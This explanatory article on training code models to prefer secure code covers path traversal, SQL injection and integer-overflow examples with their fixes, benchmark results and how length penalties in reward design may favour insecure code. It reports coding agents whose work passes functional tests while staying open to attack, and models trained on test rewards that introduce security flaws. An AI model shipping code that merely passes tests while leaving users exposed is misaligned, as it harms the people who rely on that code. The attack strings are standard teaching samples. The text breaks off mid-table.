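# Training code models to prefer secure code when it is longer than the insecure version

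## What does it mean to train a code model to prefer secure code?

A code model is a language model that writes or edits programs, sometimes as an agent that also runs commands and tests. Most programming requests have several workable answers, some of which contain a vulnerability, or a flaw that an attacker can use to make the program do something it should not. Secure-code training is further training that tries to make the model pick an answer without such a flaw, even when the request does not mention security. Other defences, such as a security reminder in the prompt or a review of the finished code, leave the model unchanged.

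The trouble is that vulnerable programs usually work. A user who tries one out on ordinary inputs will see nothing wrong.

### Two pairs of programs

Suppose a user wants a Python function that lets visitors to a website download files from one folder. A code model might write four lines:

```python
def download(name):
    base = "/srv/files"
    path = os.path.join(base, name)
    return send_file(path)
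```

The function joins the name the visitor typed to the base folder and returns the file at that location (`send_file`, like `abort` below, comes from Flask, a Python web framework). A visitor who asks for `report.pdf` gets the report, but one who asks for `../../etc/passwd` makes the function open `/srv/files/../../etc/passwd`. The operating system reads each `..` as "go up one folder", so the visitor receives the server's list of user accounts. This weakness is called path traversal, and MITRE's *CWE-22* works through the same attack on a social network's profile pages.

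Three more lines stop it:

```python
def download(name):
    base = "/srv/files"
    path = os.path.join(base, name)
    path = os.path.realpath(path)
    if os.path.commonpath([base, path]) != base:
        abort(403)
    return send_file(path)
```

The call to `realpath` works out where the path actually leads, and the next two lines reject any path outside the folder. The function has to resolve the path before checking it. MITRE gives the example of a program that only checks whether a path begins with `/safe_dir/`. The input `/safe_dir/../important.dat` passes that check but points outside the folder. A seven-line function with a careless check can be as open to attack as the four-line one.

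The second pair concerns SQL, the language in which programs query databases:

```python
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The upper line pastes the visitor's text straight into the query. Someone who types `' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row and gets the whole table, an attack called SQL injection. The lower line passes the name as a parameter, separately from the query, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a name to look up and never as a command. The secure version here needs no extra lines and is four characters shorter.

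### Weaknesses, fixes and tests

The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered catalogue of kinds of software weakness. For example, path traversal is CWE-22 and SQL injection is CWE-89. CVE numbers, from a related catalogue, instead identify individual flaws in particular products.

When programmers repair a vulnerability, the project's history keeps the code from before and after, and these two versions form a fix pair. Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, collected 4,900 such repairs from 580 open-source C and C++ projects as training material. They wanted repaired code because a model can't learn how to do something risky safely from a file that never does anything risky. The repair to the download function is an additive fix, which inserts lines and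 deletes none, while the SQL repair rewrites a line.

Functional tests check whether a program does what the user asked on ordinary inputs, such as a request to download `report.pdf`. Security tests check whether it withstands an attack, such as a request for `../../etc/passwd`. Both download functions pass the same functional tests, but only the seven-line one passes the security test. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) built the *CWEval* benchmark this way, with 119 small tasks in five programming languages. For each task they wrote one secure solution and at least one insecure solution, and made sure that both kinds pass the functional tests. This shows that the weakness is real and that a programmer can avoid it without giving up any of the requested behaviour.

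It also means that training on functional tests alone gives the four-line and seven-line functions identical scores, so any push towards the secure one has to come from something other than those tests.

### What training changes

A language model handles text as tokens: short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a run of spaces. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software around it picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

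$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the request and $y$ is a program of $T$ tokens. Take the download function after its third line. If the model puts a probability of 0.8 on `return` and 0.1 on `path`, it will mostly write the insecure version. "Preferring" secure code means nothing more mysterious than this: the model puts more probability on secure programs than on insecure ones. Nothing in the procedure favours good code as such. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, made this point about GitHub's assistant Copilot, which generates the likeliest continuation of the code before it, whether or not that is the best one.

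Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to shift these probabilities. The simplest method is fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that each becomes more probable. For security, the examples could be the repaired halves of fix pairs. Plain fine-tuning on those alone exposes the model to plenty of seven-line functions but gives it no direct evidence that the four-line ones are worse.

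In preference optimisation, each training item holds a request, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The model learns only from the difference between the two answers. If they differ in both security and length, the item alone does not show which difference made one answer preferred.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several programs itself instead of learning from ready-made answers. A scoring procedure gives each program a number, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring programs more probable. If a program gets one point for passing the functional tests and one for passing the security tests, the insecure four-line function gets a reward of 1 and the secure seven-line function gets 2.

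That sum is easy only because the attack on the download function is already known. For a program nobody has seen before, the trainer needs a security signal, which is some indication of whether the code is secure. It could come from an analyser that searches source code for known bad patterns, a trained detector, another language model acting as judge, or a real attack on the running program. For example, GitHub's analyser CodeQL has a rule for the flaw in the four-line function, as GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression* describes.

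### Counting programs that are secure and also work

A useful measure has to test the same program for both function and security. As Peng and colleagues point out, a model scored on security alone can avoid every vulnerability by writing a program that does nothing.

Two measures do this. The secure-and-correct rate is the share of tasks whose solution passes both the functional and the security tests; papers call it func-sec@1, sec_pass@1 or SecPass. The Effective Safety Rate (ESR) gives partial credit. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, define it as

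$$\text{ESR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \cdot s_i$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $f_i$ is a functionality score between 0 and 1, and $s_i$ is 1 if the checker judges the code secure and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a model answers five download tasks like the one above, with four functional tests for each task. The programs and their results are invented:

| Program | Functional score | Secure? | Secure and correct | Adds to ESR |
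|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: seven lines, with the path check | 1.00 | yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| B: four lines, no check | 1.00 | no | 0 | 0 |
| C: check so strict that it blocks legitimate subfolders | 0.50 | yes | 0 | 0.50 |
| D: refuses every request | 0.25 | yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| E: two lines, using Flask's `send_from_directory` | 1.00 | yes | 1 | 1.00 |

The model scores 80% on security alone and 60% on functional passes alone. Its secure-and-correct rate is 2 out of 5 (40%), and its ESR is 2.75 out of 5 (55%). Program D is useless, but it still gets a quarter of a point because one functional test checks that a request for a missing file fails. A model can therefore raise its ESR without producing any more deployable programs, so ESR and secure-and-correct figures are not interchangeable. Program E is secure because the Flask function checks the path internally, which makes it the shortest program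 in the table and one of the two best.

How $f_i$ is measured also matters. On CWEval, Wu and colleagues use the fraction of tests passed. Their other security benchmark has no functional tests, so a language model grades each program from 0 to 5 instead.

Researchers often draw many programs per task and ask how likely it is that at least one of $k$ attempts passes everything. With $n$ samples, of which $c$ are secure and correct, the estimate for one task is

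$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For $k = 1$ this is $c/n$. If 2 samples out of 10 are good, the figure is 20% for one attempt and 78% for five. The one-attempt figure is closer to what users get if they accept the first answer.

### How often models write the insecure version

Pearce and colleagues ran the first systematic study of the security of Copilot's code in August 2021, two months after its release. They wrote 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious way to continue could introduce a known weakness, and requested up to 25 completions for each. They found about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs vulnerable, using CodeQL where it could decide and inspecting the rest themselves. They counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely contained the weakness that the unfinished program was written to test.

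Both running examples appear in their data. In the three path-traversal scenarios, 29 of 48 programs were vulnerable, compared with 33 of 57 in the three SQL-injection scenarios. The shares are nearly the same, although a secure query does not have to be longer than an insecure one. Three scenarios per weakness is a small sample, but the similarity makes it hard to attribute insecure code to brevity alone.

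The 40% figure comes from scenarios designed to invite vulnerable code, so it is not a rate for everyday programming. Pearce and colleagues also didn't check whether the code did what the prompt asked, so a program that updated a database record instead of deleting it could still count as non-vulnerable.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on larger jobs and scored both functionality and security. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 feature requests for real Python projects and covers 79 CWEs. To build a task, they found a change that had repaired a vulnerability, went back to the version just before it, and used an agent to remove the feature containing the flaw. An agent then wrote a request for that feature from the vulnerable version, so that details of the repair could not leak into it. The functional tests come from the existing project and the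 security tests from the repair. A task qualified only if the project without the feature failed both sets of tests, the vulnerable version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both. People then reviewed every security test and rewrote those that only one particular repair could pass.

One task, from the web framework Django, asks for a function that verifies passwords. An agent's version returned at once when an account had no usable password, which is functionally correct but lets an attacker work out which usernames exist by timing the responses. The secure version runs a fake verification so that the response takes about as long as a real one, but these extra steps don't improve the result on a functional test.

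In the first round of results, the agent SWE-agent with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks, but passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%. Telling the agent which CWE to avoid raised the share passing both to only 15.1%, which is one reason to consider training as well as prompting.

By 2026 agents had become far better at the functional half. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, reached a functional pass rate of 93.01% on SusVibes and a secure-and-correct rate of 28.49%, in runs that Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, reported. In whole tasks, that is 173 working solutions, of which 53 were also secure. Someone who checked only that the feature worked would have accepted the other 120. (The scoring tolerates a few test failures on some tasks,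 and the same model averaged 68.82% and 20.25% across three agent programs.)

The problem is less severe for short, self-contained functions. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek et al., 2026) tested 32 models on CWEval and found that in every model family, the newest generation writes more code that is both secure and working than the earliest generation tested. But every family still produces some code that works and is insecure. Among the newest flagship models, such code made up between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of all single attempts.

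The proposal is to train code models so that, when two programs both do what the user asked, the one that withstands attack gets the higher score, even if it is longer. The extra lines don't raise the score by themselves.

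## Is secure code really longer than insecure code?

Secure code is usually longer than insecure code, but not by much. When programmers repair a vulnerability in a C or C++ function, the function gets longer in at least four cases out of five. Secure versions of whole web applications are about 6% longer than insecure ones. But many repairs don't add length, some make the code shorter, and when the secure and insecure programs do different jobs, the insecure ones are longer.

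### What repairs do to a function's length

Fix pairs allow the cleanest comparison, because both versions do the same job in the same project. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, studied the pairs in PrimeVul, a public collection of C and C++ functions taken from changes that repaired vulnerabilities. Measured in tokens over the complete function, the fixed version was longer in 81.1% of the training pairs. In the separate test set, it was longer in 475 of 564 pairs, equally long in 25 and shorter in 64. Most of these increases were small, and only 91 of the 564 repairs lengthened the function by more than 15%.

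Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, found that the function grew in a higher share of pairs, 87.5% of a sample of 1,000 in C and C++. Of these pairs, 423 also come from PrimeVul, so the result isn't an independent confirmation. The rest come from ARVO, a collection of reproduced vulnerabilities, and from repairs of flaws with CVE numbers. If the PrimeVul pairs behave like those Bian and colleagues counted, the function must have grown in about nine out of ten of the remaining pairs.

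Ties, where both versions are the same length, may explain part of the gap between 81.1% and 87.5%. Cichoń and Dmitruk's sample has no ties, as the function grew in 875 pairs and shrank in the other 125. In PrimeVul's test set, the function grew in 84% of all pairs, or 88% if the 25 ties are left out.

Mislabelled pairs are a bigger worry, since a change that repairs a vulnerability can also touch functions that were never vulnerable. But in half of Cichoń and Dmitruk's sample, someone had reproduced the flaw by running the program. Even if all 125 shrinking pairs were in that half, the fixed version would still be longer in 375 of those 500 pairs. The differences are small here too, with 56% of all the pairs differing in length by less than 5% and only 12% by more than 20%.

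*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for one dataset, DeltaSecommits, where the vulnerable code is 20% longer on average across 1,618 pairs. The way the datasets were built doesn't obviously explain the conflict, because DeltaSecommits also consists of real repairs to C code, which its creators found through two public vulnerability databases, OSV and NVD.

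The results may differ partly because an average and a share of pairs measure different things. Suppose nine repairs each lengthen a 100-token function to 105 tokens, and a tenth cuts a 1,000-token function to 640. The fixed version is longer in 90% of these pairs, yet the vulnerable versions are 20% longer on average. Real data would need many large deletions to produce the same result, which seems unlikely given how little most repairs change. Melo and colleagues mention the 20% only while checking that length doesn't explain their main finding, and the cause is still unknown.

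The share is the more relevant figure for training on pairs, because each pair supplies one comparison regardless of how long its functions are. But all three datasets contain only C or C++. Programmers in those languages have to write many checks by hand, such as whether a position lies inside an array, so the shares may be lower in Python or JavaScript.

### Three kinds of fix

Whether a repair lengthens the code depends on what was wrong with it. Take a C function that looks up an entry in a table of `n` items:

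```c
return table[i];
```

If an attacker controls `i`, this line can read memory outside the table. An additive fix puts a check in front of it:

```c
if (i < 0 || i >= n) return -1;
return table[i];
```

A substituting fix replaces something unsafe with a safer equivalent of about the same length. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) gives the example of the C function `gets`, which reads a line of input of any length, and `fgets`, which takes a maximum length. The paper also lists off-by-one errors and encryption keys that are too short. Correcting `<=` to `<` makes the program one character shorter, and changing a key size from 1024 to 2048 doesn't change its length.

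Some security fixes delete a dangerous feature. For example, Flask's debug mode lets a developer run code from the browser when an error occurs. On a public website, an attacker may be able to do the same, so the fix is to change `app.run(debug=True)` to `app.run()`.

Fixes that remove code matter more than they might seem to. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) found 995 vulnerabilities in 567 Python programs written by seven AI tools. The most common flaw, debug mode left on, accounted for about 260 of them, more than a quarter, and fixing it makes the program shorter.

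Many real repairs mix these kinds. Bian and colleagues describe one in SerenityOS, an open-source operating system. Its function for reading ZIP files could read past the end of the data. The repair added checks on two lengths and corrected an existing check.

Models seem to struggle most with fixes that add code. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, asked language models to repair 21 short programs, each with one well-known vulnerability. They fixed 27 of 28 SQL injections, where the fix is to swap in a parameterised query. In Python, they fixed only two of seven path traversals and none of three open redirects (a flaw that lets an attacker send a site's visitors to another site), both of which require adding a check. The samples are small, and there are exceptions in both directions. For example, the models added the missing check in four of five programs that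 fetched any web address a user supplied, but in one language they replaced a weak password hash in only three of seven attempts.

In 16% of the 131 repairs, the model removed the insecure code without adding the defence that should have replaced it. If a program stops hashing passwords with a weak algorithm and stores them as plain text instead, it becomes shorter but less secure.

### What security adds to a whole application

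Function pairs can't show how much longer a secure application has to be, because an application has many places to defend but also a lot of code unrelated to security. In *BAXBENCH*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) measured this for web backends, the parts of web applications that run on the server and answer users' requests.

The benchmark has 28 scenarios, such as a calculator, a message board and a file search. A model must build each one in 14 frameworks (ready-made foundations for web applications) across six programming languages, which makes 392 tasks. Functional tests send requests to the finished application and check the answers. Security experts also wrote attacks for each scenario, covering 3.3 CWEs on average. An application counts as insecure if any attack succeeds. Some attacks use only requests that any visitor could send, while others also involve checking the application's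 files and database afterwards for problems such as passwords stored without protection. The tests don't depend on how the code is written, so the same ones work for every framework.

The best of the 11 models, all from early 2025 or before, produced code that was both secure and correct only 35% of the time. Roughly half of the working applications were open to attack, so Vero and colleagues had plenty of secure and insecure solutions to compare. For each model and task, they compared the average token counts of working solutions that withstood the attacks and those that didn't. Across all models and tasks, the secure solutions were 5.9% longer. For an insecure backend of 1,000 tokens, that is 59 more tokens, or perhaps half a dozen lines.

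The figure was similar for most models, apart from Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.5%. It varied more between frameworks, from 0.9% for aiohttp (Python) to around 10% for Gin (Go) and Express (JavaScript).

The calculator scenario had a high overhead of 15.1%. The application receives an arithmetic expression as text, such as `2*(3+4)`, and returns the result. In many languages the quickest solution is to pass the text to `eval`, a function that runs text as code. `eval` handles every valid expression, but it also runs any code an attacker sends. A secure calculator has to check the text first, and those checks take up a noticeable part of such a small application.

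To calculate the 5.9% average, Vero and colleagues had to skip every task for which a model didn't produce both a secure and an insecure working solution. The average therefore leaves out tasks that a model never managed to secure, which may need the most extra code. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, wrote only one solution per task in each round of testing. A single solution can't be both secure and insecure, so the estimate probably comes mainly from the other eight models. A careful solution may also contain extra error handling that adds tokens without affecting security.

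### Longer programs from different authors

Comparisons between authors are harder to interpret because one author's program may do more than another's. Morkonda and colleagues gave seven tools the same 81 requests and counted lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines. They looked for vulnerabilities with CodeQL and OpenAI's GPT-4o, so their vulnerability counts are approximate.

| Tool | Length of its programs | Vulnerabilities found |
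|---|---|---|
| Amazon CodeWhisperer | among the longest | 98 |
| IBM watsonx | shortest | 120 |
| Claude 3 | among the longest | 173 |

Of the two tools that wrote the most code, one had the fewest vulnerabilities and the other had the most. The other four wrote medium-length programs and had between 148 and 158 vulnerabilities each. Watsonx had the second-lowest total but the most vulnerabilities per line. That rate is a poor measure of security, since adding ten harmless lines to a program would lower it without fixing anything.

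In the study, the more secure programs were longer in some cases but not in others. They were longer when the request was for a function that runs the system command `ping` to see whether a web address responds. Watsonx wrote seven lines that pasted the user's text straight into the command, so an attacker could add commands to it. CodeWhisperer wrote 43 lines that checked the input first and ran the command more safely. When Morkonda and colleagues told watsonx to validate and sanitise the input, its program grew to 36 lines and became more secure.

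Another request was for a function that returns an image by name. Here watsonx wrote two safe lines using Flask's `send_from_directory`. Google's Gemini wrote a longer function that was open to path traversal. Its extra lines checked that the visitor had supplied a name, which is useful, but didn't check whether that name pointed to a file outside the intended folder.

Rashidi compared 411 programs written by nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 117 human answers from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The tasks were security-sensitive, such as password storage and database access. The models' programs averaged 50 lines and the human answers 14. On a security score from −1 to 1, the models' programs averaged 0.40 and the human answers 0.12.

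The security score should not be credited to the extra 36 lines, because forum answers are often fragments meant to go inside a larger program, and many predate current security advice. The score also comes from searching the text for known good and bad patterns, and a complete program has more room for the good ones. However, models more often wrote passwords and secret keys directly into the code, because a complete program needs some value there to run. Human answers tended to leave that part to the reader.

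Comments also accounted for some of the models' extra length. Rashidi measured a comment ratio of 0.17 in the models' code, against 0.054 in the human answers. Comments can warn programmers about a danger, but they can't stop an attack because the computer ignores them. Bian and colleagues added meaningless comments to the vulnerable version of the SerenityOS function until it had gained as many tokens as the real repair added. The function was exactly as vulnerable as before, but a trained detector classified it differently. The functions in PrimeVul keep their comments, so a note explaining a repair can account for some of the growth in its fix pairs.

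### Why the pattern reverses

When two programs do the same job, the longer one has so far usually been safer. But across functions that do different jobs, Bian and colleagues found that longer functions were more often vulnerable. They sorted PrimeVul's 184,427 training functions into five groups by length, and the share of vulnerable functions rose with each group, from 0.27% in the shortest (up to 79 tokens) to 9.38% in the longest (661 tokens or more).

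These findings are compatible. A long function generally does more, so it has more places where a programmer can forget a check. Adding one forgotten check makes the function safer and slightly longer, but many other places can still go wrong. The four-line download function becomes safer when it grows to seven lines, but a 300-line file manager may still contain more flaws than either version. Long functions may also be labeled vulnerable more often, because PrimeVul's labels come from past repairs and a longer function has more lines for a repair to touch.

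The strength of the trend depends on the dataset. In PrimeVul, the vulnerable share is 34 times as high in the longest group as in the shortest. In three similar datasets, the ratio is about 13 (MegaVul), 7 (ReVeal) and 6 (BigVul).

Bian and colleagues also tested picking the longer of two functions as the more vulnerable one, based only on length. On PrimeVul's test set, this was right about 81% of the time when a vulnerable function was paired with an unrelated function that had no known flaw. When the vulnerable function was paired with its own fixed version, it was right only 13.6% of the time, counting ties as half.

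Reversing the rule would make it right on about 86% of fix pairs but wrong on most unrelated functions, so a training method that uses length as a sign of security would have to compare only answers to the same request. Even then, it would pick the wrong program in about one pair in seven, and it would give a vulnerable function full credit for added comments.

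## Why do models write the short insecure version in the first place?

Code models probably write insecure programs mainly because they learned from public code that often lacks security checks, and because few requests mention security. Rewards based on functional tests don't correct this, and a penalty on output length would probably make it worse. Any particular long program also tends to be less probable than a short one, but this explains less than it seems to.

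### Insecure examples in the training data

A model learns to continue code the way its training data does, and much of that data is public code that nobody checked for security. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, predicted that Codex would pick up "bad habits" this way. When prompted to set up encryption, Codex models of every size frequently chose clearly insecure settings, and larger models were not reliably better. This fits the prediction, since a model that imitates its data more closely also imitates the flaws.

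Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, found one missing check in code from all seven models they tested. The models came from five companies, and each answered 500 requests for security-sensitive code. This line reserves memory for `n` whole numbers:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes four bytes. If the program calculates the size in 32 bits and `n` is 1,073,741,825, the true result is 4,294,967,300, which is too large to store. The value wraps around to 4, so the program reserves space for one number and then writes over a billion. An additive fix rules this out:

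```c
if (n > SIZE_MAX / sizeof(int)) return NULL;
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

None of the seven models consistently wrote the check. Blain and Noiseux looked for such flaws with Z3, a program that searches for input values that make a formula true, in this case values that make the multiplication wrap around. Their analyser judged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs vulnerable, with rates of 67% for memory allocation and 87% for integer arithmetic. Z3 found specific values that trigger 1,055 flaws.

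These figures are probably too high for ordinary use. The formula allows `n` to take any 32-bit value, but other code in a real application may already limit it. Most current computers also calculate this size in 64 bits, where a positive 32-bit `n` is too small to cause the problem. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company that makes the analyser, but they reproduced six of seven selected flaws by running the code.

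They blame the training data, arguing that C code on the internet overwhelmingly lacks this check. That is plausible, and it would explain why competing companies' models fail in the same way. Their study documents the failure, but they didn't count how often public code includes the check, so the explanation is unconfirmed.

*Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) connects the two more directly, for the path traversal flaw in the download function. The researchers found the same vulnerable file-server pattern many times on GitHub, in different styles. They then asked chatbots to write a file server without third-party libraries, and attacked the resulting programs. Even when they asked for a secure server, 56 of 80 programs were vulnerable. The chatbots included GPT-3.5, so the rate is out of date, but it shows that explicitly asking for security didn't reliably stop chatbots from reproducing a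 common vulnerable pattern.

Training data can't be the whole explanation, because models don't simply reproduce the average of what they read. Rashidi's comparison with Stack Overflow, which favoured the models overall, found a "secure filename" safeguard in 23% of the relevant model programs and in none of the human answers. Models must have learned such defences somewhere, perhaps from documentation and newer projects. Their training data therefore contains both secure and insecure habits, and something else must determine which one appears.

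### Why a longer program is less probable

Taking logarithms turns the product of a program's token probabilities into a sum:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A probability is never above 1, so its logarithm is never above 0, and each extra token can only lower the sum.

Suppose an insecure program has 30 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and a secure one has 45 tokens with an average of −0.4. The secure program is more predictable per token, at about 67% compared with 61%. But the total log-probabilities are 30 × −0.5 = −15 for the insecure program and 45 × −0.4 = −18 for the secure one, so the insecure program is $e^3 \approx 20$ times as probable.

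This comparison covers only two exact texts, so it may not fully explain why models leave out checks. A programmer can write the path check in many ways, with different variable names, error codes or library functions. The chance of getting a secure program is the sum of the probabilities of all these versions. If more than 20 secure versions were each as probable as the one above, together they would be more probable than the insecure program. The insecure program also has variants, but its shorter text has fewer places to vary.

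Models also choose one token at a time rather than comparing finished programs. Suppose that after the third line of the download function, a model gives `return` a probability of 0.4 and `path`, which begins the check, a probability of 0.6. If it starts the check, it chooses evenly among ten ways of writing it, and every other token is certain. The insecure program then has a probability of 0.4 and each secure program only 0.06, but the model still writes a check 60% of the time. If the software always picks the most likely next token, the model writes a check every time.

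How often a model writes secure code depends on how much probability it gives to starting a check, not on the extra length by itself. Length matters more when a procedure compares whole texts. Beam search, for example, keeps several partial answers and returns the one with the highest total probability. Preference optimisation also compares whole answers, which is why some of its formulas divide by length.

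### The 92% result

*Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?* (Melo, Reis and colleagues, ICST 2026) measured these probabilities on real repairs and reported that models were biased towards insecure code in about 92% of fix pairs.

Their dataset, DeltaSecommits, has 2,516 pairs covering 2,422 distinct vulnerabilities (the abstract gives the second number as the number of pairs). They kept only repairs that changed a single file, and compared the changed lines and their surroundings before and after. The six models had between 3 and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. All were base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions. The models didn't write anything in this study. Melo and colleagues gave them both versions and calculated three measures:

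| Measure | How it is calculated | Pairs where it favours the secure version |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | total log-probability | 15–16% |
| Fluency | average log-probability per token, expressed as perplexity | 73–76% |
| Confidence | how concentrated the model's predictions are, averaged over tokens | 72–76% |

The ranges cover the six models. The 92% is the share of pairs in which at least one measure favours the vulnerable version. That condition is easy to meet. If the three measures were independent and equally likely to favour either version, at least one would favour the vulnerable version 87.5% of the time. The measures are partly correlated, so chance alone would give a lower figure.

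Most of the result comes from the total, which is lower for longer code. The repaired snippets were on average 71 to 136 tokens longer, depending on the model's tokenizer. In about 60% of pairs, the secure version scored better on both per-token measures but worse on the total, as with the 45-token program above.

(The C pairs from DeltaSecommits discussed earlier pointed the other way, with vulnerable code 20% longer. That comparison covered 1,618 pairs, while this one includes more than a dozen file types, which may explain the difference.)

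Melo and colleagues deliberately didn't correct the preference measure for length, because they regard the penalty on longer repairs as part of what they want to measure. They did check whether models were more likely to prefer the vulnerable version when the length difference was larger, and found almost no correlation (−0.078 for one model). They concluded that length doesn't explain the effect.

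That check is weak because it tests whether a larger length difference matters more than a smaller one. If a few dozen extra tokens already reverse the ranking, adding another hundred changes nothing, and the correlation stays near zero even though length determines the ranking in most pairs. A better test would compare only repairs that leave the length unchanged.

The paper's opening example is a repair to NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, that moves an existing check so that it runs before the code it protects. The published scores imply that the vulnerable and repaired versions are about the same length, at roughly 187 tokens each. DeepSeek-Coder gave the vulnerable version a total log-probability of −300.2 and the repaired one −305.1, which makes the vulnerable version more than 100 times as probable. Length can't explain that difference, so at least some of the bias toward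 vulnerable code is real. But this is a single example, chosen to illustrate the problem.

Length also biases the per-token measures. Later tokens are often easier to predict because the model has seen more of the surrounding code, so a longer snippet can get a better average without being more natural. The 73–76% for fluency therefore doesn't prove that models prefer secure code.

Melo and colleagues also argue that a model that always picks the likeliest token will write the version with the higher total probability. The 60% example shows why that doesn't follow. Their study establishes that a particular vulnerable text usually has a higher probability than a particular repaired text, but it doesn't establish how often models write vulnerable code.

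### What functional tests and length penalties reward

Later training could correct these habits, but functional tests give both download functions the same reward of 1. If the model wrote the insecure version 80% of the time before this training, that reward does not favor the secure one.

Functional tests may slightly favour the insecure version, because a path check can contain a mistake, such as blocking legitimate subfolders. If 95% of programs without a check pass but only 90% of those with one do, training will make checks less common, even though correct checks lose no marks.

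*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested four open-weight models on the CWEval tasks with no special prompting, and 29.2% of their functionally correct programs failed the security tests. A reward based on function alone would have counted all of those programs as successes. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent trained on test rewards, warns users that the tests cover only part of a program's behaviour and that agents trained this way can introduce security flaws.

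Now add a penalty for length. Developers have good reasons to want one, since shorter answers cost less to generate and are quicker to read. With a functional score $F$, a program of $T$ tokens and a penalty of $\lambda$ per token, the reward is

$$R = F - \lambda T$$

If the four-line function has 40 tokens and the seven-line one has 70, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.001$ per token gives the insecure function a score of 1 − 0.040 = 0.960 and the secure one 1 − 0.070 = 0.930. The difference is $30\lambda$, so the insecure function scores higher under any penalty above zero.

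Even a tiny length penalty may still favor insecure code. Some reinforcement-learning methods generate a group of answers to the same request, subtract the group's average reward from each reward, and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. In a group of four secure and four insecure functions that all pass the tests, suppose the shorter, insecure ones earn 0.96 and the secure ones 0.93. The average is 0.945 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so the insecure functions score +1 and the secure ones −1. A penalty a thousand times smaller produces the same scores, because length is still the only thing that makes the rewards differ within the group.

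The penalty favours the shortest program that passes, which is sometimes secure. It would favour Flask's `send_from_directory` over both download functions, and the parameterised SQL query over the insecure one. But secure code is usually a little longer, so a penalty would more often favour the insecure version.

No published experiment appears to measure how a length penalty, or an instruction to be concise, affects the security of code, so the harmful effect is an inference from the arithmetic. *ShortCoder* (2026) describes training that could be used to test it. The researchers fine-tuned a model to write compact code and cut its output by 18.1% to 37.8% compared with other models, while keeping correctness comparable on a standard programming benchmark. They measured correctness, token counts and readability, none of which would reveal a missing path check.

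The effect could also be small. A model told to be brief may first drop comments and explanations, which doesn't make the code less secure. It may also leave out optional features, which gives attackers fewer targets.

Comparing existing short and long programs can't settle the matter. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) found that in code from real ChatGPT conversations, C and C++ programs without memory errors averaged 48 lines, while those with memory errors averaged 106. The longer programs, like PrimeVul's longer functions, were probably doing more.

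### Requests that don't mention security

Users could make up for this by asking for secure code, but they rarely do. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a language model to sort the English conversations by the user's first request, and found about 8,000 requests for new code and 21 about secure coding. In the 1,214 conversations where a scanner flagged ChatGPT's code, only six follow-up messages concerned security. The model may have missorted some messages, so the exact counts are uncertain, but an error large enough to change the conclusion is unlikely.

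Professional developers also usually leave security out of their standing instructions for coding agents. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 software projects. Of the files analysed for content, 75.9% included test procedures and only 14.8% covered security. An agent working from such files often has test instructions but no written warning that an attacker might use its code.

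The wording of a request affects how secure the code is, even when the wording has nothing to do with security. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) reports that models introduced more vulnerabilities in Python, Java and C/C++ as requests became less clear, complete and consistent. In *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026), eight models wrote vulnerable code 66% of the time when the requirements were ambiguous and 52% of the time when the task set security against functionality. One explanation is that the conflict makes the security concern explicit in the prompt.

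### Knowledge that models hold but don't use

If models write insecure code because the prompt doesn't mention security, a reminder should help. Reminders do help, but by widely varying amounts. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that involve no training: a general instruction to write secure code, and BRACE, which names the likely risks.

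BRACE first gives the task to a separate language model, which lists the CWEs most likely to arise. For the download function, a good list would include CWE-22 (path traversal). Software then checks the list against the official catalogue and adds the catalogue's descriptions and recommended defences to the request. The code model then writes the program as usual.

| Test | No reminder | General reminder | BRACE |
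|---|---|---|---|
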